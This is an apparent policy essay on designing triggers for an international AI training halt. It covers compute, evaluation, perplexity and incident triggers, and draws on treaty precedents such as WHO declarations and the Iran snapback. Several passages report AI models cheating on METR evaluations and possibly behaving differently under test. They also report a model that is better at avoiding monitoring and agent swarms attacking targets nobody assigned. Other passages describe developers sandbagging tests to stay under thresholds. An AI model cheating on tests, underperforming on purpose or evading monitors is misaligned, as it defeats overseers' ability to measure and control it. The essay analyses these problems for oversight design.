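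Governments also have a cruder option that needs no new chips. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power for inference. It considers this relatively simple to enforce, but intends it only as a stopgap. A government with the legal power could order such a pause at home within days. A pause between rival governments would still depend on inspectors being able to tell inference from training, so one agreed in a crisis would at first rely mostly on intelligence agencies and on the difficulty of hiding 100,000 chips.

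A register of chips would remove part of this delay, and A and B could agree to set one up now without accepting a halt. Inference-only chips are harder to prepare. Manufacturers have little reason to build them on a large scale before a pause, because most buyers want chips that can also train models. Governments, in turn, will hesitate to agree to a long pause until these chips exist. A conditional agreement could help by requiring both governments to pay for a first batch before the trigger occurs. With a shelf-ready draft, work on the chips would probably start only after the crisis.

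## What could serve as a trigger, and can it be measured?

Inspectors can't measure how dangerous a model is, so a treaty has to base the decision to stop training on something measurable that tends to rise with the danger. People have mostly proposed training compute, capability evaluations, the share of AI research that AI does, and incidents that cause a stated amount of harm. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested another trigger, perplexity, a statistic that measures how well a model predicts text.

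| Trigger | What it tracks | Who holds the data | How to stay just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run | The developer, and the cloud company if the developer rents its chips | Spend compute in ways that the treaty doesn't count |
| Capability evaluation | What a model can do in a test | The testers, usually on the developer's terms | Test an early version, or test with poor software |
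| Share of AI research done by AI | How much a developer relies on AI to improve AI | The developer | Relabel the work, or add human tasks to the total |
| Incidents causing stated harm | Damage that has already happened | The developer, the victim and investigators | Dispute the cause, or pay the victim to keep quiet |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | The developer | Add abilities after the stage that perplexity measures |

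A government can help its companies do all of these things. It can also train its best model in a military laboratory and never tell the treaty's inspectors that the model exists.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of the five to check from outside, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it only "an imperfect proxy for risk". Some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless, and some trained with little could be dangerous.

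There is no agreed compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues review several treaty proposals, including one from Miotti and Wasil that would set the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and one from the campaign group PauseAI that would set it at 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the gap between those two proposals equals more than eight years of progress in algorithms.

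Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and another 4 × 10²⁴ for further training that teaches it to reason and use tools. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ exceeds a 10²⁵ threshold, but the model falls under it if the treaty counts only pretraining. The developer could also train a small new model on data written by a large existing one. The new model would pick up some of the large one's abilities in a run well under the threshold.

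Alternatives to compute are harder to use as triggers. Inspectors could count a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, but these are harder to monitor than compute. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data.

### One model on both sides of a line

Capability evaluations track the danger more closely, because they measure what a model can do. But a score also depends on the test and how the testers run it. Three 2026 results for OpenAI's models could each have put a model on either side of a trigger.

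In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts. If a treaty's trigger were a time horizon of 24 hours, whether a model had reached it could also depend on how evaluators counted cheating.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Is the 24-hour trigger met? |
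|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's (both are Anthropic models). The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

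METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Both intervals in the table include the 24-hour line, so even the first row doesn't show that Sol was below it. Two governments could each pick a row in good faith and disagree about whether training had to stop.

METR's standard method also gives developers an odd incentive. A model that cheats more gets a lower score, so cheating, which ought to worry inspectors, would help keep it under the trigger. Counting cheating as success would avoid this, but it credits a model with tasks it may not be able to do.

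The second result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model. A trigger set at 80% would be met only with the second setup.

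The standard software is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for a trigger, because anyone trying to do harm would use whatever software worked best. Because the score depends on the software, a model can also cross a threshold long after its training has ended, when somebody writes better software for it.

The third result was OpenAI's own judgement of Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework, and on 1 September it declared that Astra had. A treaty triggered by the declaration would have given companies 25 more days than one triggered by the earlier statement.

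### How to pass a test by doing badly

Keeping a model's test score below a threshold is easier than getting a high score. A developer can test an early version, give it weak instructions, or leave a dangerous subject out of the training data and teach it later. Models may also behave differently during tests.

Righetti, one of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review, makes the useful argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. But failing the test suggests safety only if the testers got the model to do its best.

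Outside testers don't fully solve this, because the developer usually controls their access. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when testers find a dangerous ability in one company's model, other developers also pause related work, and nobody resumes until they reach certain safety thresholds. A company that tests honestly and reports a danger would therefore lose less ground to its rivals, though it would still usually do better if it found nothing.

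Some triggers depend on how much a model has improved. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only after a model that "advances the frontier". The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would apply only to much more capable models. Under either rule, a developer could split one big improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them counted.

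### The share of AI research done by AI

This trigger is the closest to what A and B fear in the earlier example, which is AI that speeds up the development of its successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly this summer, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants regulators to make companies publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

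But a company could measure the share of research that AI does in several ways. Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code, runs half of its experiments and chooses 5% of its research questions. Any of these figures could reasonably count as the share, and only the first would meet a 60% trigger.

The company can also change the total number of tasks it counts. If AI does 600 of its 1,000 research tasks, the share is 60%. If managers also count 300 routine tasks that people do in other departments, the share falls to 46%, although AI is doing the same work.

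These disputes matter most when AI does a large share of the work. Suppose AI does its share instantly and people take as long as before on the rest.

| Share of the work done by AI | How much faster research goes | With 5 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 6.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 20 times |

Real research wouldn't speed up this much, because AI's work takes time too and experiments have to wait for chips. But a 5-point disagreement that hardly matters at 50% could mean a twofold difference in speed at 90%, which is a good reason to set the trigger low.

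Checking the share would mean looking at how a company uses its models every day. AI Futures Project says auditors would need to be able to tell which interactions with AI automate AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows how hard it is to make that distinction, because it exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could also make it more useful for building the next one.

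According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks that limits on training computers and on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get around than assessments of how models behave. He is probably right about the limits on using AI to improve AI, because relabelling a task is easy.

### Incidents that cause harm

An incident can serve as a trigger without a forecast, and the public can understand it. It is also the only trigger for which someone outside the developer is likely to have evidence. A hospital, for example, knows when its systems have stopped working. But the developer may hold the best evidence, which is the record of what its agents did. A treaty should therefore treat missing records the same way as a refusal to be tested. Otherwise, a developer could protect itself by keeping fewer records.

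Damage often comes too late to serve as a warning. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the July Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar flaws could have caused a catastrophe. If a treaty had set its trigger at a billion dollars of damage, the July attack would not have met it. The first attack to meet it might be the swarm he fears, which could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

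Drafters could instead define the incident as AI agents attacking a target nobody told them to attack, regardless of how much damage they cause. The Hugging Face attack would have met this definition, and so might some of the less severe incidents that Amodei says have happened across the industry, including at his own company. Tying a halt to a trigger the industry has already met more than once in a year would mean halting immediately. This trigger would work better for a milder response, such as a compulsory investigation or more frequent tests.

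Splitting harm into smaller incidents can also keep it below the trigger. If the threshold is 10,000 computers, ten attacks on 2,000 each would not reach it unless the treaty adds them together. A developer will usually say that the attacks were unrelated, particularly if different versions of its model were responsible.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November OpenAI offered a measure that avoids some of these problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that the best single guide to a model's general ability is how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on up to *pₙ*, then

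log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measured the log-perplexities below on its own internal code. The middle column assumes that it used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
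|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't predict |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he doesn't say what the limit should be or when it should start.

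On 30 November OpenAI turned this into a wider proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

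Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a better algorithm improves pretraining, the model will predict text better and its perplexity will fall, whereas a compute threshold would miss the improvement.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself. Companies test on different data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The last is a problem for a treaty because the measurement will have to become more precise when the danger is greatest. Text is never completely predictable, so perplexity has a lower limit, and as models approach it, smaller and smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability.

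The most serious of the four problems may be the progress that a perplexity limit misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, mostly from teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit set slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress.

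Companies' scores are hard to compare partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 1,000 bytes of text, and each has a total surprise (the sum inside the formula) of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between a model with transformative hacking skills and GPT-3.5.

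Dividing by bytes gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, suggested that companies might switch to this measure. He also reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for a Microsoft model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He could make that comparison only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's way of splitting text and had special access to OpenAI's test data.

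A Chinese company won't get OpenAI's internal code to test on, so American and Chinese institutes would have to assemble their own test text, preferably written after the models finished training. They would also have to agree on the mix of languages, because a model trained mostly on Chinese will predict Chinese better.

A developer could still cheat easily if inspectors had no access to the model itself. Developers usually want a low perplexity, but one trying to stay outside a limit would want a high perplexity. It could blur the model's predictions slightly for the test and remove the blur afterwards. To prevent this, inspectors would need to run the stored weights themselves, which would be quick but would require the kind of access that Chatham House thinks China can't accept.

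### Red lines or response levels

Liu Chong, a scholar at a Chinese state-linked institute, argues for graded response levels instead of a fixed red line. The 2026 measurements are a good reason to take this seriously, because when a single line separates ordinary work from a complete halt, the whole treaty can depend on a question such as how METR should count cheating.

Suppose instead that A and B agree on monthly tests above a time horizon of 8 hours, a freeze on the size of training runs above 24 hours, and a halt above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's three readings would then lead to three different responses, but all three would justify at least the monthly tests. The governments could start those immediately and argue about the rest while the tests produced better evidence.

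Even with several levels, a developer can stay just below the threshold for any of them. A government that doesn't want to commit to a halt can also accept the mild levels and keep the top one vague. Cooperation in the poker-chip experiment depended on a clear threshold, so an agreement should state exactly where each level starts and what it requires.

The state-linked institute's argument overlaps with American ideas, although it isn't government policy. OpenAI wants successive limits. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei favours checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined level of capability can't advance until there is evidence that it has specific safety properties. An American negotiator could start from that common ground more easily than from a red line.

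### Joining triggers with "or"

Since each trigger misses some dangerous models, a treaty could use several and require action when any one is met. Suppose there are three triggers, each with a 60% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 10% chance of stopping a harmless one by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch about 94% of dangerous models but also stop about 27% of harmless ones.

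| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of three tests trigger the treaty makes it much safer, but also makes false alarms nearly three times as common as with a single test. The gain in safety will be smaller in practice because the tests can fail together, as they would if a developer hid its best model. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as electricity use, helps more than adding a fourth test of the same kind, because a trick that lowers a test score doesn't change how much electricity the developer uses.

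Drafters can also make a trigger depend on two conditions together without noticing. Scholefield and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a first filter and audit only the models above it. That saves inspectors a lot of work, but it means that a model has to be both large and dangerous before the treaty stops it. Nobody would check a small, very capable model. Random tests of models below the threshold would reduce this gap.

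### Margins below the danger level

METR's figures suggest how far below the danger level a trigger has to be. Suppose A and B think the danger begins at a time horizon of 24 hours. On METR's standard count for Sol, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the central estimate. If future tests are equally uncertain, the trigger has to be about 7 hours for A and B to be confident that a model that tests below it has a true time horizon below 24 hours.

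When METR left out the cheating, the top of the interval was about 160 times the central estimate. The same calculation then puts the trigger at nine minutes, which models passed about two years ago. So a margin can make up for the error in a fairly good test, but adding one to a test this imprecise would make the treaty require an immediate halt.

A neater rule would be to act when testers can't rule out that a model has reached the danger level. Sol would have met a 24-hour trigger on all three counts, since even the lowest reading had an interval reaching 40 hours. Astra would have met a trigger for critical hacking ability on 7 August. Developers would also have a reason to want precise tests, because a vague result would stop them. But a testing institute that wanted to stop a rival could run a short, sloppy test to produce a very wide interval, so the treaty would have to set a minimum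 number of tasks.

### Fixed review dates

Proposals differ on how often to review thresholds. Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler say reviews may need to happen every couple of months. At the rate used earlier, a fixed threshold becomes 3 times looser in a year, but only about 1.2 times looser in two months.

A review date does little if one government can block any change. The treaty could lower the compute threshold automatically at each date unless all parties agree to keep it, so that a deadlock makes the limit stricter. A government that expects deadlock might refuse to sign such a treaty, but it could accept one with a floor below which the threshold can't fall.

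Reviews should also replace outdated tests. Pachocki writes that the benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely uninformative by the time of GPT-4. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. If a treaty names a particular test, every new model will eventually pass it.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A developer that has the burden of proof gains nothing from a vague test, and it has to hand over evidence that inspectors would struggle to obtain themselves.

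This can work only if the developer has to prove something specific. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is thinking and doing. Proving that a model can be monitored is a narrower task than proving it safe in general, though it may not be easy. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring.

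The developer would also write most of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic already has one framework written to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Evaluators inside the companies might catch a misleading report, but he says the companies aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised.

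AI Futures Project prefers a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate and enforce. It thinks this would probably be the ideal system but would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do well. Its example limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company, or about 11% over a year. The TIME essay's limit of about 0.002% a year is more than 5,000 times stricter. Two governments could therefore agree that the developer must prove its case but disagree by that much about the level of risk it must meet.

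## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and what if the parties disagree?

Even if A and B have agreed on a test, a threshold and who has to prove what, someone still has to look at the evidence and announce that the halt begins, and the government with more to lose will probably object. Under earlier agreements, an outside firm applies a formula, experts make a declaration, the parties vote, or one party gives notice.

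### A formula: the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 faster than other countries could raise money to fight it. The World Bank then set up a fund to pay poor countries quickly during large outbreaks, and in July 2017 it bought $425 million of insurance for the fund, mostly by selling bonds. Investors would lose some or all of their money if a qualifying outbreak occurred within three years. In return, the riskier bonds paid 11.1 percentage points above a standard interbank interest rate (World Bank, 2017).

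For Ebola, the contract required 250 confirmed deaths, plus at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018 soon passed 250, but Artemis, a trade publication that covers such bonds, noted that investors would lose nothing unless the disease crossed a border. By late July 2019 about 1,700 people had died in Congo. Uganda had recorded only a few deaths, so the bonds paid nothing. Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) add in *The devil's in the detail* that some deaths may have gone unrecorded.

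Covid-19 did meet the conditions, which the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists. There had to be 250 deaths across developing countries, with at least 20 in each of two or more countries. Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. Laboratories had to have confirmed over a fifth of the cases, and case numbers had to be growing exponentially. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide checked the growth condition using figures from the World Health Organization (WHO).

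| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days since China first reported the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | The twelve-week wait ended | 84 |
| 31 March | Cases first met the growth condition | 91 |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide's report confirmed this | 107 |
| 27 April | The fund divided $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money had arrived | 274 |

WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, 77 days before AIR Worldwide's report. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's recorded cases when the conditions were met, so the money was early for them. But countries that test few people record few cases. Delay can also be expensive. In 2014, WHO's estimate of the cost of an effective Ebola response rose from $5 million to $490 million in about four months.

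Investors did well during the Congo outbreak because they kept collecting interest. Covid-19 then cost bondholders $132.5 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). They lost all of the riskier class of bonds and a sixth of the safer one. Poor countries received $195.8 million, about $89 million more than the $107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. Even so, the former World Bank chief economist Lawrence Summers called the scheme "an embarrassing mistake", and the bank did not renew the insurance.

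The argument was about the conditions themselves, which the bank had to make attractive to investors. Nobody needed to argue about whether they had been met. Similarly, the government whose companies are ahead would have to accept any formula for an AI halt. It would probably ask for several conditions that must all be met, each reasonable by itself, as the rule about a second country sounded in 2017.

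Although the formula did not trigger a payment for the outbreak, the fund gave Congo $50 million from a smaller pot of cash that its steering body could hand out at its discretion.

### A declaration by experts: WHO and Ebola

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's members, the organisation's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, threatens other countries through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, and governments don't vote on the decision. A declaration allows WHO to recommend measures, but governments don't have to follow them.

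On 24 March 2014, WHO officials discussed an Ebola outbreak in Guinea with 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, declared an emergency 137 days later, on 8 August. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* reports that staff had raised the possibility of a declaration two months earlier, but officials worried about angering the affected countries, damaging their economies and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca. A June memo warned that the countries could see a declaration as a "hostile act". CTV News reported that a WHO spokeswoman said the leaked documents had been misread and politics played no role.

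The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts appointed by WHO, called WHO's delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable. The causes it listed included concern about challenging governments, poor data and the small size of earlier Ebola outbreaks. WHO officials had become more cautious after critics attacked the organization for declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009. The director of an AI testing institute would face the same pressure to be cautious after one false alarm.

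The panel also found that officials were right to worry about the economic effects. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which gave countries a reason to hide outbreaks. The affected governments may have gained a few weeks of normal trade from the delay, but they then suffered both the restrictions and a much larger epidemic.

The panel also complained that WHO could only declare a full emergency or nothing, and proposed an intermediate alert. Devex reported that negotiators later drafted an "early action alert" along these lines, although a review committee had warned that such an alert would not make governments act on WHO's advice. The amendments that governments adopted in 2024 instead added a level above the existing emergency, the "pandemic emergency". They entered into force on 19 September 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to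 Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*).

Lawyers have criticised the new rules from opposite directions. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), a commentary on the law blog Opinio Juris, objects that the rules contain no clear measure of severity, so WHO could still declare an emergency over a fairly mild disease. The NUS Centre for International Law (2024), in Singapore, finds the mechanisms mostly soft, consultative or voluntary. Nina Schwalbe, an independent observer of the pandemic negotiations, told Health Policy Watch that she was deeply disappointed that governments had dropped all references to compliance.

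WHO's behaviour has changed more than its rules. On 17 May 2026 its director-general declared an emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda without first convening the expert committee. No director-general had done this before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records that one Congolese province had reported 80 suspected deaths. That is almost exactly the number in Guinea when officials held off declaring an emergency in 2014.

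The outbreaks differed in that infected travellers had already reached Uganda's capital by the time of the 2026 declaration. The director-general had also consulted both governments, and WHO thanked them for their frankness. An AI institute could expect less help from a government whose companies it was about to stop. WHO can act quickly partly because its declarations don't force anyone to do anything.

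### A vote of the parties: France and Germany

The European Union's deficit rules left the decision to the governments themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended each step against a country that borrowed too much, and finance ministers then voted on it. Each country could vote on every case except its own.

In 2003, when France and Germany were both over the EU's deficit limit, the Commission asked the ministers to find that each had done too little and to order further cuts, which was the last step before penalties. Only members of the euro area could vote on the orders. Germany's votes were excluded from the vote on its own order, which left 60 weighted votes, and the order needed 40. France and Italy had 10 each, so together with any other member, even Luxembourg, they could block it. Germany could do the same for France.

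On 25 November the Commission's proposals failed to win enough votes. The ministers instead put both cases on hold in return for promises to cut borrowing. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled that the ministers could not replace the agreed procedure with one of their own. It also found that they had been free to vote the Commission's proposals down, so the proposals remained unadopted after the ruling.

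France and Germany gained time and never paid a fine. Countries such as Portugal lost out, since Portugal had made painful cuts after ministers opened a case against it in 2002. In 2005 governments rewrote the rules to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

A vote would work even worse with two parties. If A and B both had to agree that a trigger had been met, each could veto its own halt without needing an ally. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft has this weakness, because either the United States or China could block a decision.

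### One party's notice: the Iran snapback

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new sanctions. So the negotiators agreed that any country taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken its promises. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The right to start this process, known as snapback, would expire on 18 October 2025.

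The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020 it nevertheless tried to restore UN sanctions by giving notice to the Security Council, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected this argument, and the Council's president declined to act on the notice. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

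Iran had by then exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium, so the dispute was only about whether a country that had left the agreement could still enforce it. The drafters had listed the participants but had not provided for one of them leaving.

Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September only four of the fifteen Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for another six months also won four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

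Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, arguing that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans gained a legal basis for sanctions that they and their allies would enforce, but China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, did not accept that basis. Iran's foreign minister said that an inspection arrangement made with the IAEA only weeks earlier was no longer relevant.

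The snapback worked as its drafters intended, because no government could stop the sanctions from returning in law. But it could not make governments enforce them. Enforcement would be an even bigger problem in a treaty between A and B, because the government that refuses to recognise the trigger would usually be the one that has to halt. The expiry date also meant that the Europeans had to use the power by October or lose it, whether or not that was the best moment.

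### How governments abuse triggers

A government that doesn't want a trigger to take effect can delay the decision. Delay is tempting because people are more likely to notice a false alarm than one that comes a month late. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO officials could delay without lying, by asking for better data, because the data were in fact poor. With AI, a cautious official could always ask for another test, particularly when a result depends on how the testers count a model's cheating.

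Changing a trigger's definition is safer for a government than denying the facts. The EU's governments did this openly in 2005, but the parties to an AI treaty could do it more quietly. A halt that starts when a model completes 45 research projects "without human help" would become much harder to trigger if the parties agreed that choosing which result to keep counts as human help. The treaty could allow such changes but delay them for a year, so that they come too late to exempt a model already close to the threshold.

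A party can also invoke a trigger to harm another party. The American notice of 2020 was part of a campaign of economic pressure on Iran that had little to do with saving the deal. B could abuse the clause written earlier for A and B in a similar way, because each false claim would stop A's companies for 30 days. The table shows how much of the year B could keep them idle.

| Version of the clause | Longest time idle because of false claims |
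|---|---|
| Monthly tests, unlimited claims | Nearly all of it |
| Quarterly tests, unlimited claims | A third |
| One failed claim allowed per year | 8% |
| One failed claim per year, with an answer in 10 days | 3% |

Limiting each side to one failed claim a year removes most of the problem. But a government that has used up its claim on an honest mistake could not act alone on a real danger for the rest of the year.

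Governments can also dispute who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and Russia voted for it. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for that April's sarin attack. Russia vetoed extensions of the team's mandate before and after the report, and the team shut down in November. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the convention's own organisation the power to assign blame, and no country could veto the decision.

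An attack by AI agents would be easier to dispute than a chemical attack, because the evidence would mostly be computer records. B could claim, perhaps sincerely, that A had forged them.

### Automatic effect unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best-known way of preventing a veto. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a ruling in a dispute took effect only if every member agreed, so the loser could block it. Since 1995, under a rule called reverse consensus, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The members have never rejected a ruling this way, because the winner has no reason to agree.

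The idea needs some care when there are only two parties, A and B. If a halt began whenever A complained, unless both objected, A could start it alone.

| Rule for A and B | What starts the halt | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | A and B both agree that the trigger has been met | Either of them |
| One party's notice | A or B complains | Nobody |
| Reverse consensus on a complaint | A or B complains | Nobody, since the government that complained won't object |
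| Reverse consensus on a panel's finding | An independent panel finds that the trigger has been met | Only A and B together |
| Formula | The numbers reach the threshold | Nobody, unless one side controls the numbers |

The third row adds only procedural steps to the second. Reverse consensus helps only when an independent body rules on the complaint before the halt takes effect, as a panel does in a trade dispute. The Iran snapback had no such body to settle whether Iran was in serious breach, which is partly why Russia and China could reject the result without contradicting a neutral ruling.

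### A standing panel and its empty chairs

If the parties must agree on each member of a panel, one party can stop the panel from working, as happened at the WTO. Rulings there took effect unless the members agreed by consensus to reject them, but any member could block the appointment of judges to the appeals body. The United States, which objected to how the judges had interpreted the rules, blocked new appointments until the body could no longer hear cases, in December 2019. A country that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

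A and B should therefore fill the panel before the treaty enters into force and name substitutes. They also need a rule for filling empty seats. Treaties that provide for arbitration between states often let an outsider, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, choose an arbitrator if one side won't. A panel of five could have one member from each state and three from elsewhere, so that the other three would decide if the two national members always backed their governments.

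Finding three suitable outsiders would be difficult. Most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them, or used to, and many of the rest live in countries allied with one side. The panel could also be denied evidence. If China won't let outsiders examine a model's weights, the panel would often have to base its decision on that refusal.

The panel's main advantage over a single institute's director is that its members share the blame. If it had to publish a yes or no within 14 days, with reasons and any dissents, delay would also become visible. In 2014, such a rule would have forced someone to explain in April or May why there was no emergency, though it would not have given WHO better data.

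### Temporary measures while people check the facts

The parties can also start with something smaller than a halt. The WTO's agreement on food safety lets a country provisionally restrict an import when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the country must look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An AI treaty could allow provisional restrictions on the same terms, as the clause for A and B does with its 30-day halt.

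The strength of the temporary measure should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 30-day halt does a country 1 point of harm, and that training for another 30 days after a model has become dangerous does 10 points on average. The halt is then worthwhile if the claim that the model is dangerous has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the measure only freezes the size of training runs and does 0.2 points of harm, it is worthwhile above 2%, provided that it prevents as much harm as a halt. It probably wouldn't, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. A government could therefore accept a freeze on weak evidence and still insist on stronger evidence for a full halt.

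Temporary measures can become permanent by neglect, so the halt should end automatically after 30 days unless the panel confirms the finding. The panel should not be able to extend the halt just because it hasn't finished investigating. This deadline gives B a reason to obstruct the investigation, so the treaty needs a rule that days during which B withholds records don't count toward the 30.

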